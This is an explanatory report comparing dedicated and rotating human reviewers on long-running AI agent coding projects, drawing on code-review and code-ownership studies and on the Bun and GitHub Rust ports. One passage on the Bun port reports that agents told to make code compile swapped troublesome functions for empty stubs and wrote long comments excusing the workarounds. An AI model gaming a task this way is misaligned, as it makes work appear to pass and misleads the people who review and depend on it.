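# Dedicated versus rotating human reviewers for ongoing AI agent projects

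## The choice between keeping and changing reviewers

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that pursues a goal over many steps. It reads files, writes code or text, runs tests, checks the results and continues with little instruction. In an ongoing agent project, one or more agents work on the same thing for weeks or months, and people check the results as they come in. The best-documented examples are in software. Engineers at the code-hosting company GitHub assign bugs and feature requests to its Copilot agent, which does the work and submits it. In May 2025, Microsoft began trying the same agent on the code behind .NET, a programming platform that spans millions of lines. Over ten months, the agent submitted 878 sets of changes to that code, and the team accepted 535.

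Each submission is a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that waits for review before it joins the main code. It comes with a description, usually written by the agent, and the results of automated tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer's job as working out what the change is for, assessing its risks, asking for clarification, weighing the tests and deciding whether the project can safely accept it. An escaped defect is one that passes this review and enters the project. The detection probability is the chance that a reviewer finds a given defect, and most of what follows concerns what raises or lowers it.

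Passing tests are not enough to judge a pull request. Rahman and colleagues point out that a pull request can look plausible, have a polished description and include its own generated tests, yet leave the reviewer unsure how it fits the project or who will maintain it. To judge that, a reviewer needs context, meaning knowledge of the project's goals, design and history. Context time is the number of hours a reviewer spends acquiring this knowledge before reviewing well. It matters even when nobody records it, because a reviewer who skips it misses defects.

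Someone has to decide how long one person should keep reviewing the same project. That length, measured in time or number of reviews, is the reviewer's term (auditors call this "tenure"). A changeover is when one reviewer replaces another, and an overlap is a period when both work side by side (auditors call this "shadowing").

One extreme is a dedicated reviewer, who reviews the work from start to finish or for as long as possible. The main argument for this is that one person keeps the context. If learning a project takes, say, 40 hours, four successive reviewers spend 160 hours learning it. A dedicated reviewer also remembers why the agent chose an approach in the second week, which matters when a change in the tenth week quietly undoes it. The argument is stronger for agent projects than for ordinary teams, where the person who wrote the code still knows the project after a reviewer leaves.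 When an agent wrote the code, the departing reviewer may have been the only person who understood the whole project.

Rotating reviewers, at the other extreme, hand over after a set term. Rotation is meant to limit habituation, in which reviewers scrutinize work less because they have seen so much of it, not because evidence shows it needs less scrutiny. Reviewers who keep returning to agents' work do approve more of it over time, though habituation is only one possible reason. A long-serving reviewer also comes to share the project's blind spots. Someone who accepted the basic design in the first week has little reason to reconsider it in the tenth, and may no longer notice that it could be questioned. A newcomer has no past approvals to defend. For similar reasons, US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years.

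No study has directly compared dedicated and rotating reviewers on agent projects. The evidence comes from related settings such as ordinary code review, government inspection and auditing, and it takes judgement to decide how well each finding applies to agent projects.

### Two rewrites with one engineer in charge

Two projects from 2026 show how much work can now reach one person. One is Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs that is downloaded over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that one engineer moved 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with about 64 agents at the busiest times writing some 1,300 lines a minute. The final change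 added 1,009,272 lines. To read all of it in those 11 days, Sumner would have had to read about 150 lines a minute for ten hours a day.

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in the old language should map to the new one, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. For every agent that wrote code, at least two others reviewed the result without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner spent most of his time watching this process, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions and left the code to the agents. At one point, agents told to make the code compile were replacing troublesome functions with empty stubs and writing long comments to excuse their workarounds. He added a rule that reviewers should reject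 any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment, and the problem stopped within hours.

He reviewed the finished port himself by checking that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies and enforcing the guide, and by reading a lot of the old and new code side by side. The new version also passed a test suite with more than a million checks on every platform before he merged it.

Sumner was a nearly pure example of a dedicated reviewer. He had almost no context to learn, because he had written Bun's first line in 2021. He estimated that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year to port Bun by hand. The reviewing agents were more like constantly rotating reviewers, because they came to each change without the history behind it.

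Defects still escaped. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, all since fixed. In one, an agent put in a placeholder number to be replaced later, and it stayed in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could keep track of from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the limit. Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only the regressions people have noticed, and we can't tell from it whether a second human reviewer, or a later one, would have caught any of them.

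GitHub's project, which ran for longer, replaced the TypeScript software that runs Copilot's sessions, tools and language model calls with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, the engineer who drove it, presents it in his first-hand account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), as a rewrite that would have been impractical before agents. It took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), and the team kept shipping releases throughout. Reviewers therefore faced almost nine pull requests a week, averaging over 6,000 lines each if they contained all the new code.

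GitHub advertised its port of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, thinks this is true only in a narrow sense. Agents wrote most of the code, for roughly $120,000 in model use, and Toub led the port, but teammates built the libraries that connect to it and reviewed the work. Jovanović also notes that, despite this review, no human read all 800,000 lines. By late August, GitHub (2026) was telling customers that Copilot's command-line tool now ran on the new code.

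Both cases are atypical because they are ports. Tests can compare a port's behaviour with that of the original program, so a good part of the reviewing happens automatically. When an agent builds something new, there is no such comparison and more depends on the reviewer's judgement. The cases also differ in length, which matters for how long a reviewer should serve. Changing reviewers during an 11-day project would be absurd, since a newcomer might need most of that time just to learn the code. A change is at least conceivable in a project of 14.5 weeks, and on something like the .NET code, where agents' work has no end date, people will leave whether or not anyone plans for it. Large rewrites are also becoming less unusual. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, lists both of these alongside others at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that AI has changed the economics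 of such work.

### How people review agents' pull requests now

Most agent-written code gets far less human attention than Sumner gave to Bun. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, agents alone reviewed 59%, humans alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. A human therefore visibly took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

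This is easy to overstate, because a maintainer can read a change and accept it without commenting, and the records would look the same if nobody had read it. The kind of project also matters. In repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues found surprisingly similar rates of human participation in the two groups.

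| In the same repositories | 9,616 pull requests by agents | 5,574 pull requests by humans |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Some human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Review by humans alone, as a share of those with a review | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Comments that steer an agent, as a share of human comments | 25.9% | 1.6% |

The main difference, shown in the last two rows, is that when the author is an agent, the human in the review is often telling an agent what to do next ("fix", "rebase", "run the tests") and not assessing the code. In the larger sample, these instructions made up 28% of human comments, and another 7% were commands to automated systems. Inspection made up less than the remaining 65%, because Duma and colleagues had to count "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") in the same category as detailed criticism. They also did not control for the size or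 difficulty of the changes.

Reviewers who steer an agent gain context on the project, which is a reason to keep them. But they then judge work that followed their own instructions, which makes it harder for them to find fault with it. Duma and colleagues did not examine how often the same person returned to the same project, so their figures cannot show which effect is larger.

When humans do review AI-generated code, they seem to go back and forth more. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and, according to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code written by people. This figure doesn't measure reviewing time or defects. The extra rounds might mean that the code was worse, that it came with less explanation, or that reviewers feel freer to ask for another revision when no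 colleague has to make it.

Rahman and colleagues' own survey gives some support to the idea that explanation is part of it. They questioned 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and few of the answers rejected AI work on principle. Willingness to review a change depended on whether it had a limited scope, reasons that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and own the code afterwards. Where these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, a burden the researchers call "reviewability debt". These are stated attitudes, not observed behaviour, but if they are roughly right, a project can partly control how much work a new reviewer must do to learn the context. An agent that explains its changes in its pull requests makes every changeover easier.

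### Changing, adding and choosing a reviewer

People arguing about rotation tend to cite evidence about other decisions, such as whether to add a reviewer or choose a better one. Changing the reviewer means a different person reads the next piece of work, but that piece still gets only one reader. Adding a reviewer gives the same piece two readers. Choosing a better reviewer means assigning someone with more skill or more relevant knowledge, who might then stay for the whole project.

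Suppose the present reviewer has a 0.6 probability of detecting a given defect. Adding a second, equally able reviewer whose misses are independent of the first's raises the probability that at least one of them finds it to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If the two always miss the same defects, the probability stays at 0.6 and the project pays for a second review that doesn't improve detection. A more skilled reviewer might reach 0.75 alone. Replacing the present reviewer with an equally able newcomer gives 0.6 at best, and less until the newcomer has learned the project's context.

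On these numbers, changing reviewers does not improve the review of the next pull request. It can help in only two ways. The outgoing reviewer's 0.6 may have fallen through habituation, in which case a newcomer restores it, or the newcomer may review earlier work again and find defects that were missed the first time. The second benefit takes extra hours and is lost if the newcomer looks only at new pull requests.

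Real projects combine these things. Bun added two reviewing agents per author and withheld the author's reasoning from them to try to make their reviews independent. Sumner describes the results of both together, so we can't tell from his account how much each contributed. The colleagues who reviewed the GitHub port worked alongside Toub rather than replacing him. Studies of rotation have the same difficulty when the incoming reviewer is also more experienced, or when a changeover includes an overlap. During the overlap the project has two reviewers, and any rise in the number of defects found may be due more to having a second reviewer than to the change.

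## What a reviewer gains from knowing the code

A new reviewer, even one as able as the person they replace, starts out worse at the job. Most of the loss from a changeover depends on how much worse they are and for how long. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary code review, where people review code that other people wrote.

Suppose a change deletes a check that an order's total is above zero. A reviewer who has never seen the file might ask what the check was for, and the author would have to answer without the code getting any better. Or the reviewer might raise a false alarm about the deletion, not knowing that another part of the program makes the same check. Or the reviewer might approve the change and miss a defect, not knowing that orders imported from an old system skip that other part. Someone who has worked through the file a few times may know both facts without looking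 anything up.

Researchers can count reviewers' questions and false alarms from the review records. But a mistaken approval looks the same in those records as a correct one, which limits most of the studies below.

### The learning curve at Microsoft

The largest study of this is *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015). It began with interviews of seven Microsoft developers, who rated 145 review comments they had received on their own changes. The developers valued comments that pointed out functional defects or cases where the code would fail. They gave partial credit to remarks about naming and layout, which the researchers later counted as useful. They gave no credit to praise, false alarms or questions that a reviewer asked only to understand the code.

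To extend these judgements to a much larger set, the researchers labelled another 844 comments themselves and used all the labelled examples to train a decision tree, a program that sorts items by a series of simple tests. The first test was whether anyone later changed the code within one line of the comment's location. Later tests used the length of the discussion and the comment's status, where "won't fix" suggested that the comment was not useful. On comments held back from training, 89.1% of those the classifier labelled useful were useful, and it identified 85.1% of the useful ones. It misjudged 16.6% of comments overall.

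They then ran it on 1,496,340 comments from 190,050 review requests in five projects: Azure, Bing, Visual Studio, Exchange and Office. It classified about 65% of the comments as useful.

When reviewers commented on a file they had never reviewed before, 32–37% of their comments were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65–71% for reviewers who had reviewed the file before. The share of useful comments kept rising until about the fifth review and then levelled off between 70% and 80%.

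In other words, first-time reviewers made nearly two useless comments for every useful one, while returning reviewers made about one useless comment for every two useful ones. A human author can explain why a false alarm is wrong, but an agent may follow the comment and change correct code, so a newcomer's false alarms could do more damage on an agent project than they did at Microsoft.

Having changed a file also helped, though less. In Bing, 60% of comments were useful when the reviewer had never changed the file and 71% when the reviewer had. The gain was 8 percentage points in Azure, 4 or 5 in Visual Studio and Office, and only 1 in Exchange. Reviewers who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Bosu and colleagues suggest that reviewing experience shows the larger effect because many teams let new developers review code before they may change it,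 so developers have done most of their learning by the time they first change a file.

New employees' comments also became more useful with time, but more slowly. The share of useful comments was lowest in their first three months at Microsoft and rose for about a year, from 60% to 70% in Visual Studio and from 62% to 67% in Bing. Exchange again showed no steady trend. During that year they were learning the company's tools, conventions and designs. A replacement reviewer from the same organisation already knows much of this and mainly has to learn the files, which seems to take a handful of reviews, while one hired from outside has to learn both.

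I would not read the five-review figure as a measure of learning alone, though, because nobody assigned these reviewers at random. People who had reviewed a file six times were often the ones colleagues kept asking. The curve compares everyone at each level of experience rather than tracking the same people as they gain it, so some of the rise may come from weaker reviewers dropping out.

First-time reviews were also unusual. If 34.5% and 68% are typical rates for new and returning reviewers, an overall rate of 65.5% implies that first-time reviewers wrote only about 7% of the comments. Some of these comments were probably on very large changes, which are more likely to include a file the reviewer has never seen. Bosu and colleagues found that comments on changes with many files were less useful anyway.

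The classifier is also biased. It mostly counts a comment as useful if the code changed afterwards, so newcomers score lower when they ask questions to learn. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains. Rahman, Roy and Kula (2018), in *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience*, applied a similar test to 1,116 comments at another company. More experienced reviewers again wrote more useful comments, but questions were about equally common among useful and useless comments.

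### The missing effect at OpenDev

Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, looked for the same effect in open-source software and did not find it. They took 2,500 random comments from Nova, the most active of the more than 50 projects in the OpenDev community (formerly OpenStack). Two researchers read each comment with the discussion around it, assigned it to one of 18 categories and judged whether it was useful.

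They also asked OpenDev developers to rate examples from most of the categories and got 160 usable responses. Each comment in the sample then received a score. A useless comment scored 0, and a useful one scored the average rating for its category, from 2.71 for remarks on layout to 4.50 for pointing out missing validation. Finally, they fitted a linear regression, which estimates how the score changes with one factor while the others stay the same. These are the results for the reviewer's experience:

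| Factor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews of the same file (log) | +0.017 | −0.052 to +0.086 | 0.63 |
| Share of the file's code written by the reviewer | −0.006 | −0.027 to +0.014 | 0.55 |
| Coding experience in the project (log) | +0.134 | +0.069 to +0.199 | 0.0001 |
| Earlier reviews involving the same author and reviewer (log) | −0.040 | −0.076 to −0.004 | 0.03 |
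| Months in the project | −0.006 | −0.011 to −0.001 | 0.02 |

In the rows marked "log", the coefficient is the change in score associated with a tenfold increase. Reviewers with ten times as much coding experience in the project wrote comments that scored 0.13 points higher, on a scale that runs to 4.5. Comments from reviewers who had met the same author ten times as often scored 0.04 points lower. Neither measure of experience with the file had an effect distinguishable from zero.

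These effects are small, and the model's R², a measure of fit, is only 0.026, which means all 15 factors together account for about 2.6% of the variation in scores. Turzo and Bosu attribute the poor fit to the sample, in which about 77% of the comments were useful and many concerned documentation and other small matters that almost anyone could raise. They rightly argue that a model can predict badly and still identify factors that matter, but a difference of 0.04 points is too small to justify choosing one reviewer over another.

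The negative coefficient for months in the project seems odd given the positive one for coding experience. The researchers investigated and found many casual contributors who had joined years earlier and done little since. Time in a project is a poor measure of knowledge if the person wasn't doing much, which is a reason to count a reviewer's term in reviews as well as in months.

### Why the two studies disagree

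The smaller sample at OpenDev does not by itself explain why the effect is missing there. Useful comments typically scored between 3.6 and 3.9, so if the useful share had doubled for returning reviewers, as it did at Microsoft, their average score would have risen by more than a point. The upper end of the confidence interval is only 0.086 points for each tenfold increase in earlier reviews.

The shape of the curve may explain some of the difference. If usefulness rises steeply over five reviews and then stays flat, a regression will show almost no slope when most of the comments come from reviewers past their fifth review. Turzo and Bosu expected the logarithm to correct for this, and it should have helped, but it cannot fully straighten a curve that bends so sharply.

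The studies also measure knowledge of the code at different scales. Coding experience in the OpenDev model covers the whole project. The researchers left out each person's total number of reviews in the project because it was correlated with coding experience, so the +0.134 partly reflects reviewing experience. Perhaps people who know Nova well need little time with any particular file. If so, both studies find that knowing the code helps, but their results differ on whether the reviewer has to know the file or the project.

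Microsoft's developers thought reviewers' questions were useless, but OpenDev's developers gave sample questions an average rating of 3.89, higher than the 3.71 they gave sample comments that caught logical errors. A newcomer who asks a lot of questions therefore looks bad in the Microsoft study but may look good in the OpenDev one. OpenDev's preference makes sense for an open-source community, where people rarely share an office and the review is one of the few places to explain a design.

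I find the Microsoft result more relevant to a changeover because it directly compares people who have seen a file with people who haven't. The OpenDev result is a reason not to assume the doubling will hold everywhere.

### Knowing the code and knowing its author

A reviewer who keeps reading one colleague's changes learns about both the code and the colleague. These two kinds of knowledge grow together but seem to have different effects.

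In a second analysis, Turzo and Bosu estimated what kind of comment a reviewer was likely to make. When the reviewer and the author had met ten times as often, the odds of a false alarm rather than a comment on the code's function were 13% higher, and the odds of a documentation comment were 9% higher. Reviewers with ten times as much coding experience in the project had 16% lower odds of raising a false alarm. Turzo and Bosu suggest that reviewers who know an author's strengths stop looking closely at the parts the author usually gets right. They recommend rotating reviewers where possible.

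In Microsoft's data, reviewers on the author's own team, usually four to ten people under one manager, wrote 76% of the comments. Comments from other teams were useful slightly more often in all five projects, by 3.1 percentage points in Visual Studio and less than 1.5 in the rest. Bosu and colleagues had expected the opposite, since teammates know the author and care more about the team's code. The differences are too small to be a reason to prefer outsiders, but there is no sign here that knowing the author helps.

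*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects, assumes that "review buddies" are a warning sign of poor review. It applies the term whenever one reviewer, human or AI, handles at least half of an author's pull requests, a definition that would include every dedicated reviewer. The pattern was more common where AI agents took part in reviewing, as one would expect if a project sends everything to the same tool. These findings don't show whether the buddies missed more defects.

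Managers can separate a reviewer's knowledge of the code from familiarity with its author more easily on agent projects than in an ordinary team. If reviewers rotate among projects that use the same agent, they lose their knowledge of the code at each changeover but stay familiar with the agent. The evidence above suggests that knowledge of the code is more worth keeping, and managers can preserve it by keeping the reviewer on the project and switching to a different agent. The distinction also matters for reading studies of habituation. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) orders each person's reviews of agents' work by date across projects, so it measures exposure to agents, not knowledge of one codebase.

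Familiarity with an agent can be useful too. Once Sumner had noticed his agents' habit of excusing workarounds in long comments, he could tell the reviewing agents to look for it. Learning an agent's typical faults helps a reviewer in a way that merely learning to trust it does not. The studies of human authors count meetings between two people, which doesn't show whether a reviewer learned an author's faults or just came to trust the author.

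### From useful comments to caught defects

A reviewer's share of useful comments can rise while the detection probability falls. Suppose a change has ten defects. One reviewer makes four comments, three of which catch a defect, so 75% of the comments are useful and the detection probability is 0.3. Another makes twenty comments and catches seven defects, so only 35% are useful but the detection probability is 0.7. The first reviewer would rank far ahead under the Microsoft classifier. If experienced reviewers comment less and only when they are sure, their share of useful comments will rise even if they find no more defects than before.

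Most useful comments are not about defects. In the OpenDev sample, a third of comments were about documentation, and fewer than one in five concerned how the code worked.

Studies that follow the code after release come closer to what people running a project want to know. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) examined three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process scientific and medical images. It compared defects reported after release with the share of changes reviewed, how actively reviewers took part, and how well they knew the area of code. All three review measures were significantly linked to software quality. According to Turzo and Bosu, Kononenko and colleagues also found that Mozilla reviewers with more experience of the project let fewer defects through.

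This is better evidence that knowing the code prevents escaped defects, and it supports keeping a reviewer who has that knowledge. But the evidence is observational. Projects may send their most troublesome code to their best experts, which would hide some of the benefit. Well-run parts of a project may also have both expert reviewers and careful programmers, which would exaggerate the benefit. Neither study moved a reviewer to an unfamiliar project and measured what happened.

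Individual ability may matter more than familiarity with the code. Turzo and Bosu cite work by Hatton in which the best reviewers were up to ten times as efficient at finding defects as the worst. At Microsoft, returning to a file roughly doubled the share of useful comments. The two measures are not equivalent, but the gap between reviewers is large enough that a strong newcomer could well outperform a weak reviewer who knows the code.

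### Experienced reviewers and agent-written code

Few studies have examined whether any of this holds when an agent wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that studies of agents' pull requests cover review activity, outcomes and project policies but contain little on how individual reviewers judge the changes. Human reviewers are also missing from most of the records, as Duma and colleagues' figures showed.

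In the closest study, *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) collected 9,427 completed pull requests by four coding agents and divided the 1,701 developers who worked with the agents by experience. They measured experience as the share of the project's completed pull requests that a developer had written or reviewed. They counted roughly the top fifth as core developers and the rest as peripheral.

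| Agents' accepted pull requests | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| Median review comments per pull request, where there were any | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Comments about how the code works | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| Developer changed the agent's code before accepting it | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Developer merged without running automated checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core developers commented more than peripheral developers, by a modest but statistically significant margin. They also seemed to raise more functional problems, but that finding comes from a hand-labelled sample of 340 comments, and the overall mix of comments did not differ significantly between the groups. Peripheral developers in the sample raised no problems with timing or with the handling of memory, files and other resources. Such problems are hard to spot without knowing how the rest of the program behaves. Core developers'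 suggestions were often for a different way to solve the problem, while peripheral developers more often suggested reorganising the code.

Core developers and peripheral contributors differ most clearly in how they use automated checks. One peripheral contributor asked Copilot to move a set of interface tests, told it repeatedly that the tests were failing, and then accepted the work with two checks still failing. When a core developer's agent failed a formatting check on a small fix, the developer corrected the formatting, tidied up the agent's tests and merged the fix once everything passed.

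These differences may not come from knowing the code. Core developers usually have more responsibility for a project and will have to live with the result, so they have more reason to be careful. For the comparison of checks, Cynthia and colleagues used only pull requests where the same person had given the agent its task and merged the work, so reviewers were judging work they had requested. The data also end in August 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. I think the study weakly supports the older findings. Experience in a project is still associated with closer review when an agent is the author, but nobody has shown how many defects that closer review catches.

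When an agent writes the code, a reviewer who knows the project can also pass that knowledge on to the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, including explaining the project's context and enforcing its conventions. A newcomer can't explain context or enforce conventions they haven't learned yet. If the departing reviewer has written this guidance down where the agent reads it, as Sumner did before the Bun port, the project loses less when reviewers change.

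Newcomers may also find agent-written code harder to learn. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, compared with 17% on agent-written code. Agents' descriptions may already answer the obvious questions, or reviewers may see little point in asking because an agent's explanation of why it wrote something can be plausible but wrong. In the second case, a new reviewer on an agent project loses one of the main ways to learn the code, and five reviews may not be enough.

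## Code ownership and the risk of relying on one person

Learning the code takes time, so a project's team has to decide how many people should know it. Software teams have long debated this question, which they call code ownership. Under strong ownership, one person or a few people are responsible for each part of the code and approve others' changes to it. Under collective ownership, anyone on the team may change or review any part.

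The best argument for strong ownership is that someone always knows the code and has a reason to protect it. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) suspected that when many developers share responsibility, they misunderstand one another, pursue different goals and write parts that don't fit together. The paper's first page, reproduced in Bacchelli's *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, also gives the main argument against ownership, which is that having one person in charge of each part creates a bottleneck. Supporters of collective ownership add that more people looking at the code will find its bugs sooner, and that the team doesn't lose its knowledge of a part when one person leaves.

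On GitHub, a project can use a file called CODEOWNERS to list who is responsible for which files. It can then require an owner's approval before anyone merges a change to those files. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) reports that only about 7% of GitHub's most-starred repositories use the feature.

Assigning a dedicated reviewer applies strong ownership to reviewing. Under rotation, one person is still responsible for the project at any given time, so it resembles collective ownership only if former reviewers stay involved.

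### Windows and the studies that followed

Most studies infer ownership from the record of changes. A person's ownership of a module (a file, a folder or a larger part of a program) is the share of all changes to it that the person made. Suppose a module received 50 changes before a release, of which Ana made 30, Ben 16, Carla 2 and Dan 2. Ana owns 60% of it, Ben 32%, and Carla and Dan 4% each. Bird and colleagues counted anyone below 5% as a minor contributor, so this module has two major contributors and two minor ones.

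The researchers applied the measure to the compiled program files of Windows Vista and Windows 7. In both systems, files with more minor contributors, or with a top owner who had made a smaller share of the changes, had more faults before release and more failures after it. Leaving minor contributors out of a model that predicted defects made its predictions much worse.

A compiled Windows file can combine hundreds of source files, so advice to give it a single owner is hard to follow. In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) therefore repeated the analysis on individual source files and folders in Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. Because few people work on any one source file, the researchers raised the threshold for a major contributor to 50% of the changes. In every product, files whose top contributor had a smaller share of the changes tended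 to have more bug fixes. The correlations ran from −0.25 to −0.48, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Files in which nobody had made at least half of the changes averaged six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner.

Appointing owners would not remove five-sixths of those bugs, because difficult and heavily used code attracts both more programmers and more bugs. Greiler and colleagues excluded bug fixes when they computed ownership, which removes the most direct form of this problem. They also found that a model based only on the number of edits predicted buggy files much worse than one based on ownership. Even so, the ownership model typically identified only 38% of the buggy files.

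Their interviews are as useful as the statistics. Office discouraged strong ownership, and its engineers worked on many files, but an expert in the area always heard about a change and approved it, for instance in code review. The engineers worried about files that, to their surprise, several people had been changing, but not about files they knew were shared. Greiler and colleagues link this to Martin Nordberg's distinction between collective ownership, where a group shares clear responsibility, and non-ownership, where many people change the code and nobody is responsible for it. Some files had no strong owner because one person or team was handing them over to another. A handover can create non-ownership on any project if the outgoing reviewer stops feeling responsible before the incoming one starts.

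Outside Microsoft, the case for ownership is weaker. Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the usefulness of ownership metrics in open-source software projects*, examined seven projects, including Rails, jQuery and Jenkins. They distrusted automatic bug counts, so they checked by hand which fixes made after one release of each project repaired a defect. A lower top share again went with more bugs, significantly so in five of the seven.

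They then tested whether ownership added anything to simpler measures. The number of minor contributors closely tracked the number of developers, with correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. When they compared the remaining measures in a regression, the best predictor in every project was the amount of code, the number of edits or the number of developers. The top owner's share contributed almost nothing in five projects.

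The studies agree that modules with many minor contributors have more bugs. They disagree about whether low ownership explains any of this after accounting for a module's size, how busy it is and how many people work on it. They disagree partly because their contributors differ. In Windows, most developers were major contributors to at least one module, so a minor contributor was usually an experienced colleague working outside their main area. In the open-source projects, between 50% and 79% of developers were minor contributors to every module they worked on. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), an earlier report by the Windows researchers, had already found the relationship in Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser, but its strength varied.

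Greiler and colleagues' own data also give Foucault's side some support, because the best single predictor of a buggy file at Microsoft was the number of people who had changed it. The disagreement matters less than it seems for someone planning a rotation, because on either account the warning sign is a large number of contributors, and a project that changes its reviewer every three months has only four in a year.

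Both sides cite Rahman and Devanbu's *Ownership, Experience and Defects* (2011), which examined authorship in finer detail than whole files. Foucault and colleagues cite it for the finding that buggy code was strongly associated with a single developer's work, which suggests that more people should have been involved. Bird and colleagues describe its results as similar to their own. Both readings can be right if buggy passages often have one author who seldom works on the rest of the file. Such an author would need a reviewer who knows the file.

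### Counting reviewers as owners

All of these measures ignore people who review code without writing it, which is what the human on an agent project mostly does. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, filled this gap. For each change, they divided one unit of credit evenly among its reviewers. A person's review ownership is the sum of that person's credits divided by the number of changes to the module. If each of the 50 changes in the example had two reviewers, the result might look like this:

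| | Changes written | Share of writing | Changes reviewed | Share of reviewing | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 60% | 18 | 18% | Major author, major reviewer |
| Ben | 16 | 32% | 34 | 34% | Major author, major reviewer |
| Carla | 2 | 4% | 44 | 44% | Minor author, major reviewer |
| Dan | 2 | 4% | 4 | 4% | Minor author, minor reviewer |

The older measure does not distinguish between Carla, who has read nearly every change to the module, and Dan, who has read almost none.

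Thongtanunam and colleagues studied modules from two releases of Qt and four of OpenStack, the cloud-computing software that includes Nova, in which every change had been reviewed. Between 67% and 86% of the developers who contributed to a module had written none of its code in the six months before the release, but had helped review 21–39% of its changes. Of these developers, 18–50% were on the projects' lists of core developers. In Qt, core developers had written no code for about half of the modules, but had reviewed changes in at least 92% of them.

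Modules with a defect in the two months after release had a larger proportion of contributors like Dan, who had neither written nor reviewed much. Modules without one had more people like Carla. After the researchers controlled for the size of the module, how much of it had changed and how widely the changes were spread, the proportion of people like Dan was still significantly associated with defects in five of the six releases. In four of them, the estimated chance of a defect rose steeply once such people made up more than half of the contributors.

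Foucault and colleagues' objection applies here too. Thongtanunam and colleagues dropped the number of contributors from their model because it was so closely correlated with the proportion of inexperienced ones. Some of that correlation is arithmetic. At most 20 people can each do at least 5% of the reviewing, so a module with 30 reviewers must have some below that threshold. OpenStack modules averaged 17 to 32 contributors, enough for this effect to matter. But Qt modules averaged only six to eight, and the proportion of inexperienced contributors was still by far the most important factor in the model, so the number of contributors is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

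This is the most relevant ownership study for agent projects, since it suggests that people who only review a module can protect it much as owners are supposed to. It is weaker evidence against rotation than it first appears, because rotating reviewers can still count as major reviewers. Four successive reviewers who divide a project's changes equally each do 25% of the reviewing, and even ten would each do 10%. In Qt and OpenStack, the warning sign was people who reviewed a few times and left. But the study's measure of reviewing adds up six months of activity, so it gives a reviewer the same score in the first week of a term as in the last, and cannot show how many defects got through while that reviewer was still learning.

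### When the only informed person leaves

Strong ownership has a drawback that defect counts don't measure. Greiler and colleagues quote earlier research on how programmers build "rich mental models of code that are rarely permanently recorded". When the only person with such a model leaves, the team loses many of the reasons behind the code.

Suppose a reviewer rejects an agent's plan to store finished web pages for reuse, because some pages contain customers' private details. The reviewer explains this in a call, and the agent takes a slower approach. Four months later the reviewer has left, and the agent, asked to make the site faster, proposes storing the pages again. The tests pass because nobody wrote one for privacy. The new reviewer, who has only the code to consult, sees an obvious improvement and approves it.

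Researchers estimate this risk by counting files. A file is "hoarded" if only one person still on the project knows it and "abandoned" if nobody does. They count someone as knowing a file if that person has changed or reviewed it, which is a rough proxy. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021) comments on work by Rigby and colleagues that measured the knowledge lost when developers leave. It expresses doubt that file changes capture who knows what, but offers no better measure. Thongtanunam and colleagues cite a study by Fritz and colleagues in which having written code was not strongly associated with knowing the module.

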